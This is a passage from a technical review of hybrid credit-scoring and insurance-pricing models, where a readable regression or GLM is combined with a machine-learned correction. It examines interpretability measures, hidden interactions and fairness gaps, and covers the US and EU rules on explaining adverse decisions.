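On UK Credit, the regression and the full model never disagreed about a decision, but this is weak evidence that the coefficients describe the full model. The decision is whether an applicant's predicted risk is above 50%, and only 4% of applicants defaulted. A 4% risk means odds of 1 to 24, so an average applicant's odds would have to rise 24-fold to reach the cutoff. Almost any two sensible models would put nearly everyone below it. Even a rule that gave every applicant a 4% risk would probably disagree with the full model on close to 0% of decisions.

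A lender with such customers would refuse people at a risk well below 50%, say anyone above 8%. Suppose the regression gives an applicant log-odds of −2.7, a risk of 6.3%, and the network adds 0.5, which raises the risk to 10%. The regression alone would approve this applicant and the full model would refuse them, yet the DDR at 50% counts the case as agreement. Such cases could be common, since the correction supplies a quarter of the variation in scores. The same problem affects Give Me Some Credit, where the DDR is only 3.4% although the correction supplies 60% of the variation.

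Medina-Olivares and colleagues designed the fairness penalty to work on whole score distributions because lenders change their cutoffs with capacity and appetite for risk. The same argument applies to the DDR, which would be more informative if it were calculated at the lender's own cutoff or plotted over all the cutoffs the lender might use.

### Which measure helps with which aim

The DDR is the right measure for predicting decisions, as long as it uses the real cutoff. The EVR is more useful for predicting scores. When the two parts of the model are uncorrelated, the correlation between the regression's score and the full score is the square root of the EVR, which gives 0.99 for Thomas, 0.87 for UK Credit and 0.73 for Taiwan.

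Neither measure shows whether the coefficients give true reasons. Someone who reads UK Credit's coefficients would predict every decision at the 50% cutoff correctly and still be wrong, for 43% of applicants, about which way the worst input moves their score. The CSER tests whether the coefficients get this direction right. Passing it is only a minimum, because a coefficient with the right sign can still be far too large or too small. The lowest and highest values alone show an inspector only that there are faults, while a CSER for each named input would show where to look.

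None of the three measures can put an upper limit on the harm to any one applicant, because they all average or count over a population. With an EVR of 95%, the correction could be small for everyone, or it could be zero for 99 applicants in 100 and more than twice the standard deviation of the regression's scores for the other one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) proposes the interpretability ratio, which avoids this averaging because it is calculated separately for each case.

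All these results come from credit, but insurers use the same structure, for example in the CANNs that Holvoet and colleagues tested, so an insurer could calculate the EVR and CSER for its own hybrid. It would have to orthogonalise first, or the EVR could again exceed 100%. The DDR would need a new definition, such as the share of customers whose price the correction changes by more than 10%, because a premium is an amount, not a yes-or-no decision. In 2022, *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* gave lack of interpretability as one reason why CANNs could not yet replace insurers' production GLMs. An insurer could use these measures to see how serious that objection is for a particular tariff. It couldn't rely on the credit figures instead, because an insurer's GLM often already contains curves and interactions that findr leaves to the network.

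## Where does the opaque correction concentrate in insurance models?

In an insurance hybrid, the correction mostly changes predictions for combinations of characteristics, such as new cars that run on petrol, and for ranges of a numerical variable where a straight line fits badly. It changes the totals for whole categories, such as everyone in one region, much less, because a fitted GLM already gets those right. An inspector who checks one rating factor at a time may therefore find nothing wrong with the GLM, even when the correction changes its prices a great deal.

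### What fitting a GLM guarantees

Insurers usually fit a claim-count GLM by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed claims as probable as possible. If μᵢ is the GLM's expected number of claims for policy i and Nᵢ is the number the policy had, the fit of a Poisson GLM maximises

Σ (Nᵢ log μᵢ − μᵢ)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. With a log link, this gives one balance equation for every input j, where xᵢⱼ is policy i's value for that input:

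Σ xᵢⱼ (Nᵢ − μᵢ) = 0

For the intercept, x is 1 on every policy, so the predicted claims add up to the observed total. For a yes-or-no input such as living in a city, x is 1 for city drivers and 0 for the rest, so the predicted and observed totals match within both groups. In a GLM with a coefficient for each of 21 regions, they match in every region.

The guarantee is weaker for an input that enters the model as a single number. If age enters this way, the errors multiplied by age must add up to zero, but the errors at each age need not. A GLM could predict 10 claims too few for drivers aged 20, 20 too many for drivers aged 50 and 10 too few for drivers aged 80, and still satisfy the equations for both age and the intercept.

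The remaining errors must come from curved effects of numerical inputs, interactions between inputs, information the GLM lacks, or chance. The equations hold only for the training data, so a category's total can be wrong the following year.

An invented portfolio shows how much an interaction can hide. It has 1,000 years of cover in each of four groups, and its claims match the true rates exactly.

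| Car | True claims per year | Observed claims | GLM's predicted claims | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, diesel | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | × 0.5 |
| New, petrol | 0.15 | 150 | 100 | × 1.5 |
| Old, diesel | 0.15 | 150 | 100 | × 1.5 |
| Old, petrol | 0.05 | 50 | 100 | × 0.5 |

New cars, old cars, diesel cars and petrol cars each had 200 claims in 2,000 years of cover. A GLM with separate terms for age and fuel therefore gives both a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.10 claims a year for everyone. It passes every one-factor check, but its prediction is twice the true rate for half the drivers and a third below the true rate for the other half.

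A correction that learned the pattern would be the only part of the model that distinguishes these customers. Its factors average exactly 1, and the explained variability ratio is zero. Someone who read only the coefficients would conclude that fuel has no effect on the price, although in the hybrid model changing the fuel triples the price or cuts it by two-thirds.

A table of age against fuel would reveal the problem, but an actuary has to know which table to make. With p inputs there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 for the nine inputs in the French motor data and 1,225 for an insurer with fifty. There are even more combinations of three.

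### Which rating factors IBLM corrects

The most detailed evidence by rating factor comes from the French portfolio. Gawłowski and Wang restate the booster's output using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. For a numerical input, they divide the SHAP value by the input's value and add the result to the GLM's coefficient.

The correction factors average close to 1, but their distribution has a long tail, so some policies get a far larger change than most. Gawłowski and Wang recommend examining the policies in the tail, since they may be the GLM's worst errors, outliers or cases from sparse parts of the data.

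In the paper's worked example, the booster cuts a 61-year-old's predicted claims by 62%. This example shows how unevenly the correction can be spread across the inputs. The figures below follow from the paper's coefficients for this policy.

| Input | Effect in the GLM | Effect after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age, 2 years | × 0.89 | × 0.49 |
| Vehicle brand, B12 | × 1.70 | × 1.41 |
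| Fuel, petrol | × 1.40 | × 1.23 |
| Driver age, 61 | × 1.05 | × 0.94 |
| Vehicle power, 10 | × 1.00 | × 1.07 |
| Area, E | × 1.01 | × 1.01 |

On the link scale, vehicle age accounts for about 60% of the cut. Across the test set, its corrected coefficients form two groups, one near the GLM's value and the other well away from it. Gawłowski and Wang attribute the split to fuel, because the largest changes for the newest vehicles occur in petrol cars. But part of this pattern comes from the method's arithmetic. The method divides the SHAP value by the car's age, so the same SHAP value changes the coefficient ten times as much for a one-year-old car as for a ten-year-old one.

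For vehicle power, the correction reverses the coefficient's sign on many policies. The GLM's coefficient is −0.0003 per unit of power, so the GLM hardly uses power, and even a small correction can change the sign. In the worked example, the reversal raises the prediction by about 7%. The larger problem is that the GLM makes power seem not to matter.

The correction also reverses the sign of the age coefficient for drivers between 22 and 38. It raises the coefficient for younger drivers, while Gawłowski and Wang consider the GLM's fit good for older ones. Here too the original coefficient is close to zero, because one straight line has to cover all ages. The effect of age also reverses outside that range. The 61-year-old's age raises the prediction by 5% in the GLM and lowers it by 6% in the hybrid.

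Area and vehicle brand both enter the GLM as categories, so the balance equations cover both. The booster makes only tiny changes to the area coefficients, within the GLM's margin of error, but its changes to several brand coefficients exceed that margin. The largest is for brand B12, which Gawłowski and Wang suggest the GLM may be overpricing. The GLM already matches the average for B12 cars in the training data, so it can't be overpricing them as a group there. More likely, it overprices some B12 cars and underprices others, depending on characteristics such as the car's age.

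### Finding the missing interactions

SHAP plots leave an analyst to judge by eye which inputs interact. Havrylenko and Heger automated the search in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*. They train a CANN on top of an existing GLM and use the network's weights to rank the pairs of inputs. The score for inputs a and b is

score(a, b) = Σⱼ influenceⱼ × min(|weight from a to neuron j|, |weight from b to neuron j|)

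The sum runs over the neurons in the first hidden layer, and each neuron's influence is calculated from the sizes of the weights on its paths to the output. The formula takes the smaller of the two weights because a neuron combines a and b only if both feed into it. For each of the highest-ranked pairs, Havrylenko and Heger then fit a small GLM that keeps the original predictions fixed and adds one interaction term.

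A test of the method used two million simulated records with ten inputs and known true rates. Those rates contained two interactions that the GLM lacked: x₄ with x₅, and the square of x₅ with x₆. The method ranked these pairs first and second, with scores of 70.0 and 37.3. It scored x₄ with x₆ almost as high, at 34.8, although those two inputs don't interact in the true rates. This is probably because both interact with x₅.

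Most of the correction's advantage in this test came from the interaction between x₄ and x₅. On held-out data, the GLM had a deviance of 0.3314 and the CANN 0.3049. Adding x₄ × x₅ to the GLM lowered its deviance to 0.3134, which closed 68% of the gap. Then adding x₅ × x₆ made no difference to four decimal places, but adding x₅² × x₆ lowered the deviance to about 0.310. So an inspector who knows which two inputs interact may still not know how the correction combines them.

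On the French data, Havrylenko and Heger started from a more careful GLM than IBLM's, with a flexible curve for driver age. The CANN lowered the held-out deviance from 0.3749 to 0.3636. The ten pairs of variables with the strongest interactions in the CANN all include either vehicle age or the bonus-malus score, a French measure that rises after claims and falls after claim-free years.

For comparison, they trained boosted trees on top of the same GLM and ranked pairs of inputs by Friedman's H-statistic, which estimates how much of a pair's joint effect comes from interaction.

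| Pair of inputs | Rank in the CANN | Rank in the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and bonus-malus | 1 | 5 |
| Vehicle age and fuel | 2 | 1 |
| Bonus-malus and fuel | 3 | no interaction found |
| Bonus-malus and region | 5 | no interaction found |
| Bonus-malus and brand | 6 | 4 |
| Driver age and bonus-malus | 9 | 3 |
| Driver age and region | 15 | 2 |

The interaction between vehicle age and fuel type is the most dependable finding. It ranks first or second by both methods, and it also appeared independently in IBLM's booster and in the earlier CANN analysis from which Havrylenko and Heger took their GLM. The evidence for an interaction between driver age and bonus-malus score is also fairly good. Gawłowski and Wang report it too, but they support it by noting that young drivers tend to have higher scores, which shows that the two inputs are correlated, not that the effect of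 one depends on the other.

Beyond these pairs, the rankings depend heavily on the method. Two corrections to one GLM can concentrate in different places, and here the trees had the lower deviance (0.3431). The top choice also varied between two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity. One selected bonus-malus with region, and the other selected vehicle age with fuel. All ten small GLMs had the same held-out deviance, 0.3696. Ten different interactions are unlikely to help equally, so some of the improvement over the original GLM may come from something else that the small GLMs share.

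Even without a reliable list of pairs, an insurer can check whether the correction fixes real errors. Havrylenko and Heger grouped held-out policies by the ratio of the CANN's prediction to the GLM's, then compared predicted and observed claims in each group. No single rating factor would identify these groups, and the GLM's predictions for them were off by an average of 0.033 claims a year, about a third of the portfolio's average rate. The CANN's were off by an average of 0.007.

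### When only the correction receives the data

A correction can also concentrate on information the GLM never receives. Duval and colleagues tested this in *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data*, using 117,268 contracts from a Canadian insurer and records of almost 118 million trips. In their hybrid, the GLM has eleven mostly traditional inputs, such as vehicle age and years licensed. The network receives the same inputs plus 71 numbers about driving, including the share of driving done in each hour of the day and the share of trips whose top speed fell in each range.

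They also built a version without a network, a formula that uses 13 features of the driving data a person can understand, such as the share of driving at night. The table gives the reduction in deviance on held-out contracts, compared with one rate for everyone.

| Inputs | Formula alone | Formula with network |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional inputs | 5.23% | 5.53% |
| Traditional inputs and driving data | 5.68% | 5.78% |

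Adding a network without new data improved the formula by 0.30 percentage points, while adding the 13 readable features improved it by 0.45. The full hybrid improved it by 0.55, so the readable features alone achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Most of what the opaque part contributed could therefore have been in the formula. The differences are small, and Duval and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 0.10-point gap between the full hybrid and the readable features alone may be chance.

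Duval and colleagues measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much worse their best hybrid predicted. The five most important inputs were traditional ones, including vehicle age, distance driven and contract length. The most important driving-behavior input was the share of trips with a top speed above 150 km/h, and driving late in the evening and at night also mattered. Gender, which has a coefficient in the hybrid's formula, ranked only 70th.

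Missing data can also distort the coefficients that an inspector reads. In the formula without driving data, each additional standard deviation of years licensed lowers the log of expected claims by 0.106. Adding the 13 driving features shrinks this effect to 0.054. About half of the apparent effect of experience may therefore reflect how, when and how fast people drive.

### Trends that the formula rules out

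Insurers also use hybrids for reserving, estimating what they will still have to pay for past accidents. They arrange past payments in a triangle, with a row for each quarter in which accidents occurred and a column for each quarter of delay before payment. The most recent rows have the fewest known cells, and the model estimates the rest.

*Stochastic loss reserving with mixture density neural networks* (Al-Mudafer, Avanzi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a standard GLM in which the expected payment in each cell is a row factor times a column factor. This is the two-by-two example on a larger scale. The fitted GLM matches the total in every known row and column, but it assumes that payments follow the same timetable in every row. If the insurer starts to settle claims faster, the timetable changes from row to row, and the GLM has no term for that.

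Their hybrid freezes the GLM and adds a neural network that adjusts both the expected payment and its volatility (how widely actual payments may vary around it). They simulated 50 triangles with a gradual speed-up in settlement and 50 with a jump in claims inflation from 0% to 8% a year. The table gives the typical forecast error as a percentage of the GLM's, so lower is better.

| Problem and forecast | Hybrid | Hybrid with limits on late payments | Network without a GLM |
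|---|---|---|---|
| Faster settlement, single cells | 64% | 74% | 31% |
| Faster settlement, total reserve | 39% | 69% | 31% |
| Inflation jump, single cells | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| Inflation jump, total reserve | 105% | 69% | 75% |

When settlement sped up, the GLM predicted too little for early accident quarters and too much for later ones. The network reduced these errors but didn't remove them. It also corrected the GLM's volatility estimate, which was too high because the GLM treated the steady change in timing as random noise. Someone who read only the row and column factors would see no sign that settlement was speeding up, even though the hybrid's forecasts partly allowed for it.

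The inflation jump was harder to model because only the last ten calendar quarters of known data reflected it. Without limits, the hybrid was no better than the GLM for single cells and slightly worse for the total. The volatility correction was also less successful in this case. The hybrid's average score across the whole range of forecast outcomes was worse than the GLM's, with or without limits.

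### What sparse data do to the correction

A correction can easily fit noise in groups with few claims. Suppose a group has 20 years of cover and a true rate of 0.10 claims per year, so the expected number of claims is two. A Poisson model gives a 14% chance of no claims and a 14% chance of four or more. Even if the GLM were exactly right, the observed rate would be zero or at least double the true rate in more than a quarter of such groups. With 2,000 years of cover, the observed rate would usually be within 15% of the true one.

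Interactions make this problem worse because they divide the data into smaller groups, each with fewer claims. Luteijn and colleagues describe this as a constant difficulty in life and health insurance, where claims are rare. They also had to change the IBLM software to account for how long each record was at risk before using it on life insurance records. Otherwise, one claim in a month of cover could look like a rate of twelve a year and count as much as a full year of experience.

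The effect of a correction where data are sparse depends on its design. For drivers aged 84 and over, IBLM's predictions stayed much closer to the GLM's than did those of boosted trees trained without a GLM. Gawłowski and Wang found that none of their models predicted well at those ages, so the GLM made the predictions steadier but not accurate.

The reserving network, by contrast, extended its correction too far. It had learned to lower the GLM's overestimates of payments for recent accidents, and it kept lowering the forecasts at long delays, where it sometimes predicted negative payments. In a 40-by-40 triangle, the last three columns contain only six known cells, and the model has to forecast the other 114. Al-Mudafer and colleagues therefore used judgement to set limits on the forecasts in those columns. The limits made the reserve estimate much more accurate after the inflation jump,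 but less accurate when settlement sped up.

Tools for detecting interactions can also give wrong results on small samples. When Havrylenko and Heger calculated the H-statistic on 5% of their simulated records, it assigned the maximum strength to pairs of inputs that did not interact. Their own score depends only on the network's weights, so a pair can rank high even if very few customers have the relevant combination.

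### How far the findings generalise

The balance equations hold for any portfolio, but the factors that get corrected may differ between portfolios. The IBLM and CANN results by rating factor all come from the same French data, so their agreement on vehicle age and fuel shows that the pattern exists in that portfolio, not that other insurers have it. Many of the strongest pairs involve the bonus-malus score, and an insurer in a country with a different system for rewarding claim-free driving may have no equivalent input. The telematics results come from a single insurer, and the reserving hybrid's results come only from simulated triangles.

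The newest evidence, from Luteijn and colleagues in 2026, covers a different kind of insurance, with 273,402 claims on American term life policies. Their GLMs and related models already had curves for the numerical inputs, so they used boosted trees mainly to look for interactions. The strongest was between the policyholder's age and the sum insured. The same method had ranked this pair second in a 2025 study of other life insurance data. Similar results from two datasets support a general pattern better than repeated analyses of one, although the American data are unusual because policies worth more than $1 million account for over 13% of the cover.

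Luteijn and colleagues tested the models on a random fifth of the records and on later years. On the random fifth, the plain GLM scored 0.0466, IBLM scored 0.0516, and boosted trees on top of the GLM scored 0.0553. On the later years, IBLM scored below the GLM, and the boosted trees beat the GLM by only 0.0060, compared with 0.0087 on the random fifth.

A random split puts records from the same years in both the training and test data, so a correction can score well by fitting patterns that don't last. The French studies of IBLM and the CANN used random splits or gave no results for later years. Their findings about where the correction concentrates describe one period of one portfolio, so an insurer would need to repeat the analysis on its own recent policies.

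## Whose decisions does the correction shape, and what must they be told?

Studies of insurance hybrids show which policies the correction changes most, but not whether it affects some groups of people more than others. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, by Belise Kanziga, Yaé Gaba and Olivier Kanamugire, examines this for a credit-scoring hybrid. Rural people and people with little schooling more often get predictions in which the correction is large compared with the regression. If a lender refuses them credit, it may have to give them reasons that can't be read from the coefficients.

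### The interpretability ratio

The hybrid's transparent part is a logistic regression. Boosted trees learn to predict its error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the regression's probability. The insurance hybrids add their two parts on the link scale, but this one adds probabilities:

hybrid probability = regression's probability + weight × estimated error

The weight is largest when the regression's probability is near 50%, and in the East African model it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the regression gives someone a probability of 30% and the trees estimate that this is 20 percentage points too high. The weight is then 0.70, so the correction is −14 points and the hybrid's probability is 16%. Finally, Platt scaling adjusts every probability using the same two-parameter curve to bring the predictions closer to observed rates.

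The interpretability ratio compares the sizes of the two parts for each person:

ratio = regression's probability ÷ (regression's probability + absolute size of the correction)

For the person above, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.44, or 0.68. Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction "fully interpretable" if the ratio is at least 0.9, "partially interpretable" from 0.7 to below 0.9, and "ML-driven" below 0.7. They write that the correction dominates the decision in the ML-driven region, but it is the larger of the two parts only when the ratio is below 0.5.

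They apply the ratio to two datasets. The first, the Taiwan dataset from the findr study, records whether 30,000 credit card holders defaulted the following month. The hybrid's results on it come from Kanziga's master's thesis. The second covers 23,524 people in household surveys from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys have no loan outcomes, so the model predicts who owns a bank account, and 14% of the people owned one.

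In Taiwan, the correction raised the AUC from 0.719 to 0.776, about the same as the 0.775 for boosted trees without a regression. In East Africa, it raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.869, slightly below the trees' 0.873. The table shows how the test cases divide among the regions. The shares of all defaults and of all account owners are calculated from the other columns and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

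| Region | Taiwan: share of people | Default rate | Share of all defaults | East Africa: share of people | Own an account | Share of all account owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interpretable | 6.3% | 69.5% | 20% | 6.4% | 53.8% | 25% |
| Partially interpretable | 28.6% | 33.4% | 43% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 48% |
| ML-driven | 65.1% | 12.5% | 37% | 59.4% | 6.5% | 28% |

### Do high-stakes decisions stay with the regression?

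Kanziga and colleagues conclude that the regression still governs most high-stakes lending decisions, because the people with the highest default rate are in the fully interpretable region. This is reasonable for the riskiest clients in Taiwan, since the correction barely improves the ranking of clients within the interpretable region (the AUC rises from 0.653 to 0.669). In the ML-driven region, the correction raises the AUC from 0.601 to 0.670.

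But the fully interpretable region is small. Out of every 1,000 clients, it contains about 44 who default, while the ML-driven region contains about 81. If a lender refused the riskiest fifth of applicants, fewer than a third of those refusals could come from the fully interpretable region, even if the lender refused everyone in it.

The formula also partly explains the pattern, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. If the regression gives a risk of 5%, a correction of just over 2 percentage points makes the prediction ML-driven, but at a risk of 70% the correction must reach 30 points. High-risk people therefore tend to have high ratios unless their corrections are also much larger.

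The ratio also doesn't show whether the correction changed the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk above 50%. If the regression gives 52% and the correction is −5 points, the hybrid approves an applicant whom the regression alone would have refused. The ratio is 0.91, so this case counts as fully interpretable. An applicant with a regression risk of 10% and the same correction has a ratio of 0.67, which counts as ML-driven, although the regression and the hybrid both approve. A decision disagreement rate like findr's, calculated at the lender's own cutoff, would count the first case but not the second.

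### The ratio depends on the label

A model that predicts default with a probability of 0.9 also predicts repayment with a probability of 0.1. With a correction of 0.05, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or 0.95, for default and 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67, for repayment. Changing the outcome's label from default to repayment therefore moves the same prediction from the fully interpretable region to the ML-driven one.

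Kanziga and colleagues note this problem and suggest calculating the ratio from log-odds in future work. Renaming the outcome only reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the ratio would stay the same. However, a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, so anyone the regression scored at exactly 50% would get a ratio of zero, even if the correction were tiny.

The ratio also includes the average level of the predictions in the regression's share. For example, suppose a regression with no inputs gives everyone a 22% risk, and the correction never exceeds 2 percentage points. Every ratio is then above 0.9, so every prediction counts as fully interpretable, even though all the differences between people's predictions come from the correction.

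The two datasets have different labels, which affects how to compare them. In Taiwan, a high probability means a likely default, so the people a lender would refuse tend to have high ratios. In East Africa, it means that someone probably owns an account, which Kanziga and colleagues treat as a stand-in for a lender's choice of whom to consider at all. On that reading, the people with high ratios would be accepted, and those turned away would mostly have low ones. At a cutoff of 50%, the model predicts an account for almost nobody in the ML-driven region.

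The two patterns are nearly opposite when it comes to explaining refusals, though Kanziga and colleagues present them as the same finding. In Taiwan, the regression accounts for most of the prediction for the clearest refusals, while in East Africa it accounts for less of it for most of the people turned away.

### Who gets the larger corrections?

The main new evidence is on how the share of ML-driven predictions differs between groups in the East African test set.

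| Group | People | Share in the ML-driven region | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 1,809 | 48.2% | 45.8–50.5% |
| Rural | 2,896 | 66.4% | 64.9–68.4% |
| Secondary education or more | 1,283 | 35.9% | 33.2–38.5% |
| Primary education or less | 3,422 | 68.3% | 66.9–69.8% |
| Kenya | 1,209 | 48.4% | 45.6–51.6% |
| Rwanda | 1,746 | 60.9% | 58.8–63.2% |
| Tanzania | 1,277 | 63.8% | 61.4–66.6% |
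| Uganda | 473 | 70.2% | 66.3–74.2% |
| Men | 1,913 | 59.5% | 57.7–61.8% |
| Women | 2,792 | 59.4% | 57.6–61.3% |

The gaps by education, location and country are unlikely to be due to chance. Kanziga and colleagues argue that the regression is less certain about disadvantaged groups, so the correction contributes more. But the way the ratio is calculated could produce much of the gap by itself. Suppose the regression gives an urban person a 50% probability of owning an account and a rural person 20%, and both get a correction of −10 points. Their ratios are 0.83 and 0.67, so only the rural person's prediction counts as ML-driven. If the model instead predicted who lacks an account, the ratios would be 0.83 and 0.89, and the rural person would have the more interpretable prediction. Recalculating the gaps with the outcome reversed would be an easy way to test whether they reflect anything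 more than low ownership rates.

The results for gender suggest that arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. The model predicts account ownership for women at only 43% of the rate for men, yet equal shares of men and women are in the ML-driven region, so equal shares there don't imply equal outcomes. The study's text conflicts with its own table on this point, because it describes gender as the one attribute that passes the four-fifths rule, and a ratio of 43% fails it. Under that US rule of thumb, each group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of a reference group's.

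How Kanziga and colleagues trained the regression also affects the size of the correction. They gave account owners extra weight so that owners and non-owners counted equally. This pushes the regression's probabilities well above the true ownership rate, and the trees then have to bring them back down. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, falls from 0.158 for the regression to 0.092 for the hybrid before Platt scaling. Platt scaling the regression without any trees gives 0.088. This scaling uses a curve with only two parameters, which a lender could easily publish, and it fixes the probabilities at least as well as the opaque correction does. Yet the trees' version of this adjustment counts as opaque in the ratio. The shares in the ML-driven region could look quite different if the study had calibrated the regression first.

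The correction rescales the predictions and also improves their ranking. To see what drives it, Kanziga and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the 2,796 ML-driven predictions. Lack of a mobile phone mattered most, followed by age, being the head of a household, and living in Kenya or Rwanda. The regression already has all these inputs, so the trees change their effects without adding new information. In this region, living in Kenya lowers the correction by 5.5 percentage points on average, before weighting. Their explanation is that the regression's Kenya coefficient reflects a country where account ownership is common, and so overstates ownership among rural and less-educated Kenyans. An inspector who read only that coefficient would miss this overstatement.

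### People with thin records

Lenders use the term "thin file" for someone with too little credit history to score in the usual way. Kanziga and colleagues expected the regression to account for less of the prediction for such people. The surveys contain no credit histories, so the researchers defined the group by low scores on an index of education, phone access and formal employment. The test set has 1,559 people in this group, and 2.4% of them own an account.

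The result went slightly the other way, with an average ratio of 0.718 for the thin-file group and 0.703 for everyone. Kanziga and colleagues suggest that the regression already predicts with high confidence that these people have no account, which keeps the weight on the correction small. But they explain the education gap by attributing larger corrections to the regression's uncertainty, and low education is part of the definition of a thin file, so the two explanations fit together awkwardly. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares averages and the other compares shares below 0.7.

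A small correction can still matter a lot for ranking people whose probabilities are all low. In the thin-file group, the correction raised the AUC by 0.058, from 0.782 to 0.840, compared with a gain of 0.015 for everyone. This evidence is weak, because the group contains only about 37 account owners and the 95% intervals for the two AUCs overlap widely.

None of this shows how a correction affects loan applicants. A rural person may lack an account because there is no branch nearby, which has no direct equivalent in loan repayment. Kanziga and colleagues planned to repeat the analysis on real microloans but dropped it when time ran short, and they did not compare groups in the Taiwan data. The study does show that a lender can measure differences between groups for each prediction, which overall accuracy figures would not reveal.

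### What US lenders must explain

American law sets the most specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must tell the applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. There is no fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

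For a scoring system, one accepted method is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to name the factors with the largest shortfalls. The invented example below applies this method to a hybrid. Each number shows how much a factor raises the applicant's log-odds of default relative to the average for people who only just passed.

| Factor | Regression | Correction | Whole model |
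|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Card balance | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Length of credit history | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

A lender that took its two main reasons from the regression would name missed payments and card balance. It would break the rule by leaving out length of credit history, the most important factor in the actual decision. If the correction for missed payments were −0.7, the notice would also list a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason against them.

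Reasons based on the regression would be adequate if they included the same main factors as reasons based on the whole model. This is likely where the correction is small, as on the Thomas data in the findr study, and less likely on data such as Taiwan's. Reasons based on the regression cannot be adequate if a main reason for the decision is an input that only the correction receives.

The CFPB commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the component the applicant failed. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both components. The rule doesn't mention machine-learned corrections, but the same reasoning applies. If the regression alone would have approved an applicant but the correction changed the decision to a refusal, the regression's coefficients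 can't explain the refusal.

Interactions are harder to explain in a notice. The CFPB's archived post *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* acknowledges that lenders may not know how to comply when the reasons rest on complex interrelationships, and points to the flexibility in the rules. A lender could name both factors in an interaction, but the applicant might not learn that only their combination was a problem.

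The Bureau was once stricter about opaque models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. It also required lenders who relied on after-the-fact explanations to be able to check that those explanations were accurate. The Bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in all that day, and NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* observes that the Bureau didn't question their content in the notice. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and regulation, so it survived the withdrawal.

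KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) reports that the Bureau took the position, in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026, that ECOA does not cover unintentional disparate impact. On that reading, a lender wouldn't violate ECOA merely because less-educated applicants got opaque predictions more often. It would still owe an accurate notice to each applicant it refused, and other federal and state laws on disparate impact remain in place.

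### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act gives people a broader right to an explanation, but for now its reach is uncertain. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right applies when a firm uses a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The Act's high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and, as GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* notes, underwriting life and health insurance. It does not include motor insurance pricing.

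A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for these uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It is less clear whether this also delays the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same high-risk classification. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act will cover private firms' high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. For older hybrids, coverage may depend largely on whether retraining the correction counts as such a change.

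Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision. An explanation based only on coefficients would probably be enough where the correction was negligible, but hard to defend where the correction decided the outcome. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people should learn which of their data the firm used and how that data led to the specific outcome. This is a campaign group's reading of the law, but a list of coefficients would clearly fall short of it for any decision with a large correction.

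Motor insurers come under existing insurance law. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, which explains how national supervisors should apply that law to AI. The Opinion takes a risk-based and proportionate approach, and it covers explainability, record-keeping and human oversight. It adds no new rules, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), and it addresses supervisors, so it doesn't give customers a new right to reasons. A supervisor might accept a brief account of a correction that changes prices by 1% or 2%, but would have good grounds to ask for more about one like IBLM's, which cut one driver's predicted claims by 62%.

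The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) notes that codes of conduct, practice standards and disciplinary procedures also cover actuaries' everyday modelling work. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's Technical Actuarial Standard 100 requires that models be fit for purpose and that actuaries tell the people who rely on their work about its important limitations. An actuary who explained an insurer's prices to its board with the GLM's coefficients, without mentioning a correction that substantially changed many of those prices, would struggle to meet that standard.

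## Can the correction be explained, limited or removed?

An insurer that doesn't want an unexplained correction in its prices can explain the correction for each customer, limit how far it moves the price, or replace the hybrid with a fully readable model. Explanations account for individual prices but don't let anyone predict the next one. A limit keeps the hybrid's price close to the GLM's even if nobody understands the correction. Readable replacements lose little accuracy on the public motor portfolios, though they may lose more elsewhere.

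### From a SHAP value to a coefficient

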